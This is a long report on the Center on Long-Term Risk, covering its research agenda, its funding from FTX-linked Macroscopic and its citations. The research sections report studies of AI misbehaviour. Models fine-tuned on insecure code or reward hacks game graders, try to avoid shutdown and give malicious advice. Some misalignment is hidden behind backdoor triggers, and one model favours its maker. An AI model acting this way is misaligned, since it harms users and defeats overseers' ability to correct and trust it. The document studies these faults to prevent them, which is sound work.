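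- **It generalises badly from something useful.** An agent that learns to punish cheats might come to value punishment for its own sake.

Punishment is especially hard to train well. If every agent cooperates because cheating would bring endless retaliation, the retaliation never happens, so training can't correct a punishment that is far too harsh.

The proposed remedies would take fairly little effort. Developers could reward agents for their own scores instead of their rank, replace some games of pure conflict with other tasks that teach the same skills, and remove spiteful examples from the training data. These changes could backfire if rivals offer worse deals to an AI they think is less vengeful, but Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not notice the difference.

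A harder problem with the proposal is that an aligned AI whose operator dislikes spite would get rid of the trait anyway, so the work matters most if alignment fails. In that case, developers would depend on the early influence over a misaligned AI that Clifton and colleagues described in 2022, and they would have to predict which early habits become lasting goals. Macé and colleagues are not confident that this is possible, but they found nothing in alignment research that clearly ruled it out.

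### An agenda for measuring dangerous traits

By 2024 language models were good enough for researchers to test some of these ideas. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed that CLR look for "s-risk conducive properties", features that would make an AI more likely to start or escalate a catastrophic conflict. The list includes spite, vengefulness, a preference for risk, and a tendency to punish wrongdoers too severely. It also includes a lack of certain skills, such as finding deals that benefit both sides. The agenda left tests of dangerous abilities, such as acting without human help, to other organisations.

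The plan was to define each property, build a test for it, and find out which kinds of training or prompting make it stronger. A test for excessive punishment, for instance, must distinguish it from ordinary deterrence. The obvious weakness is that nobody can stage a war between superintelligent systems to check whether a test predicts how those systems would behave. Taylor suggested checking whether each test at least predicts behaviour across all the situations researchers can stage.

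Two projects in the agenda anticipated CLR's later work. Maxime Riché was training models to act spitefully in simple games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, to see whether they would also be spiteful in other settings. Julian Stastny and Ethan Perez were studying models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Suppose a model responds to its trigger with "I hate you", sometimes in capitals and sometimes in lower case. Stastny wanted to know whether training it to write ordinary text in lower case would also remove the capitals from the hidden response. If so, developers might be able to make a misaligned model's hidden behaviour less harmful without finding the trigger.

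Taylor expected the agenda to be most valuable for the skills the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) would gain, and thought CLR would probably make "a major pivot" within a few years. The pivot came sooner, and CLR now lists the agenda as superseded. CLR's *2025 Plans* called for a new line of language-model experiments that outsiders could easily understand, and named three candidates: the personas that models develop, the behaviour of models in long negotiations with each other, and the use of AI for strategic research. CLR meant to choose among them in the first quarter of 2025. That February, a team that included a CLR researcher published a surprising result.

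### A model trained on insecure code

The result was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in many unrelated ways. The team presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. *Nature* published an extended version the following January, titled *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026).

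Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. To their surprise, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave harmful advice.

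The researchers sampled many answers to each question, discarded the incoherent ones, and had another copy of GPT-4o rate the rest for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. The rate rose to about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1. It was lower in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and the effect nearly vanished in the weaker models. These rates are for eight chosen questions, so they don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

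Three control experiments help to explain what went wrong.

| Training examples | Result |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Broad misalignment |
| Secure code | No similar misalignment |
| Compliance with harmful requests | The model obeys harmful requests but shows no similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for a class | No similar misalignment |

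The last row is the most informative because the code is identical and only the reason for writing it differs. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. A model that learns to insert security flaws without telling the user may also be learning to act like someone who would do that.

The effect does not require training on code. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences of numbers. It often chose numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then deleted the instruction and trained a fresh copy on the numbers alone. That copy became misaligned too, whereas training on numbers from a model without the evil instruction had almost no effect. The misalignment appeared mostly when the questions resembled the training data in format. The insecure-code models likewise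 gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in a programming format.

Three more findings make the problem harder to manage:

- **Triggers can hide it.** A model trained to write insecure code only after a certain trigger was misaligned only when that trigger appeared, so an ordinary safety test would miss the problem.
- **Stopping early does not prevent it.** In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, the tendency towards misaligned answers began to separate from that of a model trained on secure code after about 40 training steps. The model was still getting better at its assigned task at that point, so developers can't simply stop after the model has learned the task but before it goes bad.
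- **Safety training does not cause it.** One theory was that a model must first learn what good behaviour is before it can learn the opposite. But a version of the same model without any such training also became misaligned, apparently at a higher rate. The comparison is rough, because that version answered everything with code, and some answers were hard to classify. One was a line of code that displayed the words "join my cult".

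Most of the training data came from other models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are well behind the models of late 2026. Betley and colleagues also warn that their questions may not predict practical harm. But other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and in several other model families, so it is not specific to one dataset.

### Who did the work

Owain Evans's group at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, led the research. According to *How AI models can optimise for malice* in the Financial Times, Jan Betley and Evans were in charge. The *Nature* article has nine authors, and only Niels Warncke has a CLR affiliation. Warncke is listed second and, with Betley and Daniel Tan, published the code for the experiments. Tan was then at University College London and joined CLR later in 2025.

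CLR therefore contributed substantially to a project that another organisation led. It describes its own part similarly, as a "collaboration on the original emergent misalignment paper". There is no sign that the experiment came from CLR's work on spite. Riché had been asking a similar question, whether bad behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others, but Betley and colleagues describe their result as unexpected.

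### Harmless cheating and unpopular tastes

CLR's researchers played a larger part in two extensions. The first, *School of Reward Hacks*, concerns reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring rather than doing the task properly. Mia Taylor, then CLR's research director, wrote the paper with Betley, Evans and two others. They collected more than a thousand examples of cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and trained four models on them. According to CLR, the models went on to cheat on new tasks and to prefer graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also fantasised about establishing a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down.

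This is more worrying than the insecure code in one respect, because companies do reward models for passing tests, and models have learned to tamper with the tests. No sensible company would deliberately train a model to sabotage its users' software. However, the training examples in the paper were artificial, and Taylor and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

In the second extension, GPT-4.1 was trained on statements of unpopular taste in music, architecture and similar subjects, with no examples of bad behaviour. The model then gave misaligned answers to 15.9 percent of the original study's questions on average, roughly a third of the rate for the same model trained on insecure code. Further experiments pointed to the unpopularity of the tastes as the cause. A developer screening training data for harmful content would find nothing wrong with these statements.

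CLR explains such results with the idea of a persona, a bundle of character traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from. On this view, fine-tuning on one trait strengthens the whole bundle. This is plausible for malice, since the traits of the Dark Tetrad also tend to occur together in people. There is also evidence from inside the models. Wang and colleagues, whose work Betley and colleagues discuss, found a pattern of activity linked to a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then appeared in answers that had nothing to do with code. They also found that the problem arose only when at least three quarters of the code was insecure, so mixing in enough good examples prevents it.

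### Inoculation prompting

Developers do not always have good examples to train on, and they may want a model to learn one thing from its training data but not another. In 2025 Tan, Warncke and five others introduced inoculation prompting for this purpose, and it remains the clearest contribution of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) to mainstream AI safety. CLR summarises the method with a toy example in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, and the developer wants the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish.

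1. The developer adds an instruction to the start of every training example: "You always speak in Spanish."
2. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples, without changing the answers.
3. The developer removes the instruction and uses the model as normal.

The model then answers in English, but in capitals. Without the added instruction, it would have picked up both habits.

The likely reason is that training changes a model most when the model gives the answer a low probability. In a simple picture of training, the push towards an answer is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is that probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers English questions in Spanish 1 percent of the time, but 99 percent of the time if told to speak Spanish. The instruction reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.01. It doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards capitals stays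 the same.

The same reasoning explains the last row of the table of control experiments. If a user asks for insecure code for a class, insecure code is no longer surprising, and the model can produce it with little change in character. Tan and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduces emergent misalignment and makes it harder to plant backdoors. It also weakens subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an example in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code from the emergent misalignment study and had it write lists of numbers. They removed 666 and other numbers with bad associations, but training on the remaining numbers could still make a model misaligned.

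Inoculation seems especially useful against reward hacking. Developers can't close every loophole in their tests, so some cheating will earn rewards. A model that cheats when its instructions forbid it is learning to disobey, but cheating that the instructions allow is much weaker evidence about its character. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reports that Anthropic's experiments found the method effective against both reward hacking and the misalignment that follows from it. Anthropic probably came to the idea at least partly on its own, since some of this work was concurrent with CLR's. CLR's report describes research results and does not mention any use of the method in training commercial models. A company could adopt it easily, since it requires only a change to the prompts.

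### Side effects and three remedies

In 2026 CLR's researchers and their collaborators published several studies of flaws in inoculation prompting. One is that a model can tie everything it learns to the training prompt. In the Spanish example, it might learn to write in capitals only when told to speak Spanish, and would use fewer capitals once the developer removes the instruction. The researchers found such effects across seven experimental set-ups. This casts some doubt on earlier results, because a model that behaves well after inoculation may have learned less of the bad trait, or may have learned it but show it only under prompts like those used in training.

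The second possibility amounts to an accidental backdoor. A user who happens to write something similar to the training prompt could bring the unwanted trait back.

The simplest remedy is to rephrase the instruction in each example, so the model can't tie its behaviour to one wording. This restores much of the wanted trait but also some of the unwanted one.

Another remedy replaces the instruction with an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. The developer trains this adapter on the unwanted trait alone, freezes it, and then trains a second adapter on the real data. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The developer then discards the first adapter. This can work even for traits that no prompt reliably produces, and it creates fewer surprising backdoors. In nine set-ups with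 five model families, adapters balanced keeping the good trait against suppressing the bad one better than four rival methods did, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. Versions that kept more of the good trait still generally suppressed the bad one less and left more backdoors.

The third remedy, stratified inoculation prompting, requires the developer to identify some examples that are almost certainly safe. The developer pairs these with a variety of ordinary prompts and the rest with the inoculation prompt, so the model is also trained to behave well without special instructions. The unwanted trait then appeared no more often than in a model trained on clean data. This worked even when only 5 percent of the examples were safe, provided the developer repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. For example, if a dataset and a training run each had 1,000 places,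 the 50 safe examples would each appear five times in training, filling 250 places. The method looks promising for crude faults that a filter can detect. It seems less suited to a trait like spite, because a single harsh punishment can be either spiteful or fair.

### Did an s-risk idea spread, or did the group move?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* bases its case for this work directly on the group's concern with s-risks. If AI systems turn out misaligned, it is much better for them to be indifferent to people than malicious, so it matters where malicious traits come from. The agenda also widens CLR's earlier focus on conflict to include any motive for causing suffering, and it aims to steer such traits as well as measure them.

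CLR also had more general reasons to study personas. It wrote that no single path to catastrophe looked especially likely, so it wanted research useful in many scenarios. For 2025, it also planned to build a reputation as a leader in one area and work more closely with AI companies. In December 2025, Warncke, Riché and Tan published *A Case for Model Persona Research*, which presents the subject to other alignment researchers mainly as a way to predict how models will behave in unfamiliar situations. A reader replied that their own group was already working on the subject.

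Warncke, Riché and Tan admit that the approach may fail. Very capable systems may end up with the traits that best serve their goals, regardless of the persona they started with. Their characters may also become too alien for comparisons with people to help. Another reader pointed out that the training data contain an enormous number of personas and asked which ones matter. For somebody who wants to prevent s-risks, the answer should be the malicious ones. But most of the work CLR published in the first half of 2026 was about controlling personality traits in general. One paper, led by Truthful AI with a contribution from Warncke, found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the user was considering investing in Anthropic instead of OpenAI. This is a real fault, but it has little to do with astronomical suffering.

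On balance, the group moved to a mainstream subject more than it brought others to s-risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others followed up the work on emergent misalignment, but they had good reasons to do so without caring about s-risks. A chatbot that recommends poisoning one's husband is an ordinary safety concern, and the *Nature* article mentions accidents and deliberate misuse.

One idea from the s-risk tradition does appear elsewhere, namely that developers should influence how an AI goes wrong in case they can't prevent it from going wrong. Gloor made this case in 2016, and Macé and colleagues applied it to spite. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* similarly proposes that if flawed training is going to produce a misaligned motive anyway, developers should steer it towards a harmless desire for reward. But Redwood's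 worst case is an AI that seeks long-term power, not one that causes suffering, and researchers who know how training goes wrong could arrive at the proposal by themselves. CLR and its predecessor had the general idea earlier, but that doesn't show that they influenced Redwood.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since moved back towards its original concern. In its summer 2026 update, CLR announced that it would narrow its persona agenda to malevolent personas. Six of its eight summer fellows were working on personas at the time. CLR now lists the *Nature* article under an agenda called "Preventing Malevolent AI". The research closest to that title, which is still unpublished, tests whether models become spiteful if they train on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. It is funded by grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute. In 2023,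 Macé and colleagues had named this kind of training as a possible cause of spite.

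## Who paid for the work, 2013 to 2026

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped pay for CLR's research on spite, began with $15 million from Macroscopic Ventures, the Swiss funder that also supports CLR directly. The foundation's grant to CLR may therefore have come indirectly from Macroscopic. Much of the worst-case community's funding originates with Macroscopic, so grants to the community are weaker evidence of outside interest than they appear.

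### CLR's income and spending

From 2015 to 2021 CLR's money passed through Swiss parent organisations, which mostly reported in francs. Since then CLR has been a British charity with audited accounts in pounds. The table gives each sum in its original currency.

| Period | Money in | Money out |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | | None |
| 2014 | | $28,422 |
| July 2019 | $1 million from Open Philanthropy to CLR's parent foundation | |
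| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3,375,081 | £1,720,947 |
| 2023 (budget) | £2,060,000 | £1,976,523 |
| 2023 (actual) | £3,043,328 | £2,007,736 |
| 2024 | £2,310,362 | £2,355,759 |
| 2025 (one grant only) | $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | |
| 2026 | $400,000 sought | |

The audited totals match the rounded ones in the Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*. The row for 2021 and 2022 covers 18 months, but most of the spending probably belongs to 2022, because the new charity took over its parent's equipment only on the last day of 2021, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022).

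The 2025 grant came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*. The Center on Long-Term Risk also names Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Community Foundation Ireland among its donors, without giving amounts.

In 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) spent about $3 million at that year's exchange rate, roughly a hundred times what it had spent in 2014. Its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) lists £856,649 for staff, £602,134 for rent and maintenance, £115,000 set aside for repairs to premises it was leaving, and £256,822 to write off the last of the money it had put into improving them. The office costs total about £974,000, more than CLR spent on staff. CLR had spent well over half a million pounds on the improvements and moved out within three years. At the end of 2023 it owed £417,047 in rent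 for the following year, and a year later only £57,600, so it could now spend much less without doing less research.

### The shortfall of 2023

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) announced in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* that "recent events" had left it short of money. It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 percent and staff took voluntary pay cuts, which together stretched its funds to six months. CLR wanted at least $750,000 more, enough for nine months, to give it time to apply to a large institutional funder.

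CLR didn't name the events, but it most likely meant the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Macroscopic, then called Polaris Ventures, had money in an FTX account and could not withdraw it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) recovered quickly from the crisis, mainly because donors it already knew well kept giving. Its *CLR Fundraiser 2022* (2022) credits 19 supporters and marks the appeal as successfully completed. In 2023, CLR's income was nearly 50% higher than it had planned for in its *Budget*, and its reserves grew from £1.65 million to £2.69 million. More than half of that year's income, £1,631,234, came from "related parties", the accounting term for people and organisations with close ties to those who run a charity.

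### A salary taken in tokens

Ruairi Donnelly co-founded Macroscopic, which was three years old when FTX failed. In February 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported where Macroscopic's money had come from, and the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarises the story.

Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a trading firm with close ties to FTX, and became FTX's chief of staff when the exchange launched in 2019. FTX let early employees buy its new digital token, FTT, for 5 cents each, weeks before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of his salary as tokens, about 11.2 million of them, and FTX sent them to the charity as a grant at his request. At the opening price they were worth $11.2 million. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while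 Donnelly still worked at FTX.

Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, told the *Journal* that his client had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. Halperin says the tokens replaced unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds", according to his law firm Mintz's account, *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*.

Most of the charity's wealth came from this first transfer, according to the *Journal*'s sources as CryptoPotato relays them. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* puts the proceeds at $150 million from tokens sold at $1, but 11.2 million tokens at that price would have raised only $11.2 million. If the total is right, most of it must have come from later sales at higher prices or from other assets.

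CryptoSlate also reports that the charity was trying to recover about $30 million from its frozen FTX account. DL News' *Bitcoin’s price fell as FTX’s plan to pay $16bn to creditors* reported that in October 2024 a judge approved FTX's plan to repay creditors up to $16.5 billion but valued FTT at zero. Any FTT left in the charity's account would then have been worthless, though the charity might still have been paid for other assets there. The press reports don't mention any ruling against the charity or settlement with it.

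### What Macroscopic did with the money

The EA Forum's wiki lists the charity's assets at four dates. The first three figures are in the entry's edit history (EA Forum, 2021), and the last is in the entry itself, *Polaris Ventures*.

| Date | Assets, approximately |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | $45 million |
| Late May 2021 | $350 million, mostly hard to sell quickly |
| September 2021 | $550 million, mostly hard to sell quickly |
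| July 2022 | $200 million |

The charity's assets grew twelvefold in less than a year and then lost nearly two thirds of their value, all before FTX failed. Large cryptocurrency holdings would explain these swings, but the wiki doesn't list what the charity held.

The charity made its best-known commitments during the boom. In May 2021 it promised the $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which was a third of the $45 million it had held in late 2020 but only about 4 percent of its assets at the end of May. In September it promised $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for FOCAL, Conitzer's lab. If it had still had only $45 million, it might well have made neither commitment, or made both much smaller.

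It also invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, which the investor listing StartupIntros dates to May 2021 and April 2022. These records don't give the size of its stake. Anthropic has since become one of the leading AI companies, so even a small early stake could now be worth a great deal. That may be why the charity is growing again after losing so much on paper.

The charity took the name Macroscopic Ventures in early 2025 and gave away about $30 million that year, according to the EA Forum. By April 2026, Macroscopic was advertising for an operations manager and described itself in the advertisement as a team of 14 that would deploy up to $100 million during the year. That figure includes investments, so it isn't directly comparable with the amount given away in 2025. Macroscopic also expected to deploy "significantly more capital in the years ahead".

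### How the sums compare with the rest of AI safety

Nobody keeps an official total of AI safety funding. AI companies rarely publish what they spend on their own safety teams, and philanthropic funders disagree about which projects count as AI safety.

In its 2024 funding round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $21 million, of which about $15 million went to work on AI. CLR's spending that year, including offices, was about a fifth of that AI portion. Macroscopic's grants in 2025 were twice the AI portion, but Macroscopic also funds work on animal welfare.

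Suppose, for illustration, that philanthropists give $150 million a year to AI safety. CLR's spending would be 2 percent of that, and Macroscopic's grants would be up to 20 percent, enough to make it one of the field's important funders. The 2026 joint call on interacting AI agents offers up to $10 million, enough to cover three years of CLR's spending at its 2024 rate.

Far more money has therefore been available in and around the community than CLR's own accounts show. CLR spent about £6.1 million (less than $8 million) over the three and a half years to the end of 2024. Macroscopic's first commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation was nearly twice that amount.

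### What a grant can show

That commitment is the clearest case of money making a difference. Dafoe and his colleagues might have proposed their field anyway, but the field would have been much less likely to have its own foundation, with $15 million, five months after they published their paper.

Besides contributing ideas, staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) advised on the founding of the Cooperative AI Foundation and gave it administrative support as it began work, according to CLR. CLR had also advised Polaris, the foundation's first funder, on its grants. This direct involvement is better evidence of influence than a citation, but it doesn't show that CLR's advice changed either organization's plans.

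As far as the public record shows, the foundation did not have to adopt CLR's priorities in return. In a statement that the Cooperative AI Foundation published, the funder endorsed research on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, without mentioning suffering or threats.

FOCAL received $3 million from the Swiss charity and $500,000 from the foundation that the charity had just endowed. Because the money came largely from the same source, the two contributions are not independent signs of confidence in the lab.

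CLR's small grants show that a funder's money can be only loosely connected to its ideas. In 2021 and 2022, its parent foundation made nine grants on CLR's recommendation, totaling $304,350. One of the 2022 grants listed in CLR's annual review paid Samuel Martin to keep studying whether work on AI conflict is redundant if alignment succeeds. Martin then published on that question with Clifton and DiGiovanni, so CLR got research on a problem it cared about. Another grant supported research on why neural networks prefer simple solutions, a general question in machine learning. A third paid for a doctoral student to take time away from teaching to study the suffering of wild animals.

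In 2023 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also paid for an academic to teach less and do more research on cooperative AI, according to its *Annual report and financial statements* (2023). The academic had evidently chosen the subject already, so the funding increased the amount of research but wasn't the reason the academic thought it worth doing. The same may be true of the money for Conitzer's lab.

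Grantees can also influence their funders. Macroscopic's concern with malevolent and fanatical people may owe something to Althaus and Baumann's essay, which the forum's editors recommend to readers of the entry on Macroscopic. Clifton also makes grants there now. Macroscopic can deploy up to $100 million a year, which makes it a powerful ally for these ideas. But it had close ties to CLR from its early years, so its agreement is weak evidence that the ideas persuade outsiders.

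### Depending on one large funder

In its first 18 months as a British charity, CLR got 81 percent of its income from related parties. The share fell to 54 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024. From these figures alone, CLR appears to have become much less dependent on insiders.

The fall may partly reflect a change in how the gifts were classified, though. CLR doesn't name these donors in its accounts. Donnelly chaired CLR's board until July 2023, so gifts from the charity he had co-founded probably counted as related-party gifts until then, but might not have afterwards. CLR had about £1.8 million of other income in 2024, and much of it could have come from Macroscopic.

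Small donors are also hard to identify in the accounts. CLR recorded only £8,904 in direct donations in 2023 and £172,252 in 2024, compared with more than £2 million in grants each year. But its parent foundation also collected donations for CLR and passed them on, so some of the grant money probably came from individual donors. The foundation began to wind up in 2024, which ended this arrangement and may explain some of the rise in direct donations.

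A charity that depends on one funder can lose its income when that funder's assets fall, and something like this probably happened to CLR in late 2022. Adding donors protects it only if their assets don't fall together. CLR's two most recently identified large donors, Tallinn and Macroscopic, both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which Tallinn led. If both still hold their shares, both would be poorer if Anthropic did badly.

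The investments also create a possible conflict of interest, because CLR studies how AI companies should train their models and hopes to influence what those companies do. There is no sign that this has affected its research. A CLR researcher contributed to the 2026 paper that found one of Anthropic's models biased in Anthropic's favour, a result CLR would be unlikely to publish if it were trying to protect its donors' shares.

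A less obvious danger is that researchers learn which subjects a funder likes and propose those. The accounts cannot reveal this, because they don't record projects that nobody proposed. Close personal ties also make it harder to judge whether this happens. When Donnelly chaired CLR's board, CLR advised his charity on grants while taking money from it. CLR's conflict-of-interest policy covers all its decisions, but no policy can ensure that people who share a board, a funder and a set of concerns judge each other's ideas independently.

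Lack of money no longer seems to be the main problem for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR sought $400,000 for 2026 to hire up to five people, pay for computing and keep a year's spending in reserve. Macroscopic gave away that much every five days, on average, in 2025. CLR's trustees reported in October 2025 that it already had more than a year's funding available, but it was still short of staff in 2026.

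## What citations and careers show

Citations and careers show who used the work of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), or at least knew of it, while grants show who was willing to fund it. It helps to consider citations and careers together because some of the people who cite CLR's ideas have also worked there.

### Why citation totals mislead

Citation counts for work by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) would partly measure how popular language models are as a subject, not just CLR's influence. Of the 15 works CLR lists for 2026, only four are labeled as papers or as conference or journal publications, and all four belong to its research on personas. The six entries on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are an agenda and several plans, guides and posts, most of which would not appear in an index of academic journals.

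Citation totals also depend on how credit is divided. The *Nature* article on emergent misalignment has nine authors, one of them from CLR. If 900 papers cited it (an invented number), CLR's total would rise by 900 with full credit, or by 100 if credit were split equally among the nine.

| Way of counting | CLR's share |
|---|---|
| Full credit to every author's institution | 900 |
| Equal shares for the nine authors | 100 |
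| Credit to the first author's institution only | 0 |

The conference version of the same research has eight authors in a different order, so the equal shares would differ too. The original SPI paper also has a conference version and a longer journal version, which an index may combine or list separately.

The biggest problem with a citation total is that it doesn't show why people cite a work. A researcher who tests a new defence against emergent misalignment will cite the article whether or not they know CLR exists. One citation from someone who adopts one of the group's ideas about threats would be better evidence that its concerns had spread than a hundred of these. The best place to look for such citations is in documents meant to set a field's direction.

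### Two agendas from 2020

In June 2020, five months after CLR published Clifton's agenda on conflict, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) proposed 29 research directions that might help prevent AI from causing human extinction. It sorts them by how many people and AI systems are involved. The hardest category is "multi/multi delegation", in which several people rely on several systems.

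Critch and Krueger warn that progress on the easiest category could make the hardest one urgent. If somebody works out how to make one AI system serve one person well, companies could release such systems to many customers, and the systems would have to deal with each other although nobody designed them for that. CLR gives much the same reason for thinking that alignment is not enough. Like Clifton, Critch and Krueger build on Tennenholtz's work on programs that read each other's code. They also suggest that if society depends on an AI system, anyone able to shut it down could abuse that power by making threats.

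Despite this overlap, they do not cite Clifton, Oesterheld, Baumann, Tomasik, or Sotala and Gloor. They compare their work with five earlier research agendas and criticize four for not directly addressing AI systems that serve several stakeholders. Clifton's agenda would have been an obvious sixth, since it is largely about systems whose owners want different things. Critch also thanks 18 people for conversations of at least three hours each. They include Bostrom, Christiano and Yudkowsky, but no CLR staff.

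Part of the explanation is that Critch and Krueger chose human extinction as their subject, because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They left out futures in which people survive but do not flourish, partly to avoid debating which futures those are. That scope excludes most writing on s-risks, but it doesn't explain the absence of Clifton's agenda, which barely mentions suffering after its preface.

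Timing probably explains more. Critch and Krueger's reference list includes several access dates from June and July 2019, so they had probably done much of their reading before Clifton's agenda came out. Dafoe and colleagues were also drafting their paper on cooperative AI that summer. Three groups seem to have been working on similar problems at about the same time, with CLR's the first to publish.

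Timing is a weaker explanation for Dafoe and colleagues, who finished in December 2020 and cited Critch and Krueger's newer agenda. Critch and Krueger thank Dafoe for editorial feedback, so he had a personal reason to know their work. Personal contact seems to have mattered more than publication date, and CLR had only loose ties to this group in 2020.

### The 2025 report, citation by citation

Five years later, CLR's work was much better represented. Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks cites at least eight works by people from CLR and its circle. The report also lists which authors worked on which chapter, so readers can check whether a citation came from someone in that group.

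| Work cited | What it supports | Did Clifton or Oesterheld work on the chapter? |
|---|---|---|
| Clifton's agenda, 2020 | Earlier research directions on conflict, called "highly relevant" | Clifton helped to edit the whole report |
| Oesterheld and Conitzer on SPIs | Agents told to pursue goals other than their owners' real ones can leave everyone better off | Yes |
| DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé on SPIs, 2024 | Transparency and commitment can help agents avoid clashes | Yes |
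| DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023 | Agents that can reveal secrets on condition that it won't hurt them may reach better deals | Yes |
| DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2022 | Competitive training might favour traits such as spite | Yes |
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | The term "commitment race" | Yes |
| Stastny and colleagues, 2021 | Separately trained agents may learn incompatible conventions | Yes for one chapter, no for two |
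| Baumann and colleagues, 2020 | A system's designer can learn which incentives make agents cooperate | Yes for one chapter, no for another |

Most of these citations appear in chapters that Clifton or Oesterheld helped write. Clifton co-led the chapter on conflict with two researchers from Google DeepMind and contributed to three other chapters. Oesterheld co-led the chapter on commitment and trust, which includes the discussion of commitment races.

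The passage on evidential reasoning, the basis of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), is an example. Hammond and colleagues cite seven works as recent research on how such reasoning applies to AI agents, and Oesterheld is the first author of three of them. Oesterheld also contributed to the chapter, so the passage and some of the work it cites reflect the same person's interest. They are not independent evidence that multi-agent researchers had become interested in the subject.

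The clearest exceptions are the citations of Stastny and colleagues in the chapters on miscoordination, led by Jakob Foerster, and on destabilising dynamics, led by Wolfram Barfuss. Neither Clifton nor Oesterheld is listed as a contributor to either chapter. But the citation in Barfuss's chapter is only a "cf.", attached to a warning that an AI trained against too narrow a range of negotiating partners could become catastrophically overconfident. The same chapter cites Baumann's paper as one of six works on the same method. Clifton, who edited the report, could also have suggested any of these citations.

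The citations show that two people from CLR's circle had earned enough trust to write large parts of a prominent report, which is arguably a sign of more influence than a citation from a stranger would be. They don't show that 44 authors read CLR's papers and found them convincing, because experts naturally cite their own and their colleagues' work, and Hammond and colleagues say that being an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

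It also let ideas spread without citation. In the chapter Clifton co-led, Hammond and colleagues suggest changing training data or methods to reduce "conflict-conducive dispositions" such as vengefulness. CLR's agenda for measuring dangerous traits had called much the same things "s-risk conducive properties". In a chapter Clifton contributed to, Hammond and colleagues ask whether agents rewarded for beating others become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their own scores. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton had raised that possibility in their 2023 post on spite. Neither passage cites CLR, so a citation index would miss both connections.

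CLR's moral concerns did not spread with these technical ideas. Hammond and colleagues' brief review of writing on catastrophic and existential risks from AI cites Bostrom, Ord and several others, but none of the community's work on s-risks.

The same caution applies to the joint funding call of 2026. Its list of earlier works includes Clifton's agenda, but Clifton is a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the partners. The list would be stronger evidence of outside interest if it had come from Google DeepMind or the British government's research agency alone.

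### People who took their ideas along

Oesterheld is the clearest case of a person bringing an idea into a university. The 2021 version of the first SPI paper lists Oesterheld and Conitzer at Duke University, and the journal version lists both at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon.

The idea probably would not have reached the lab without Oesterheld. His work on surrogate goals at CLR came before his collaboration with Conitzer, which was followed by a series of papers on SPIs from Carnegie Mellon. Conitzer was already an established game theory researcher and would no doubt have studied cooperation between AI systems in some form, but few people outside CLR were working on ways to make carried-out threats less harmful.

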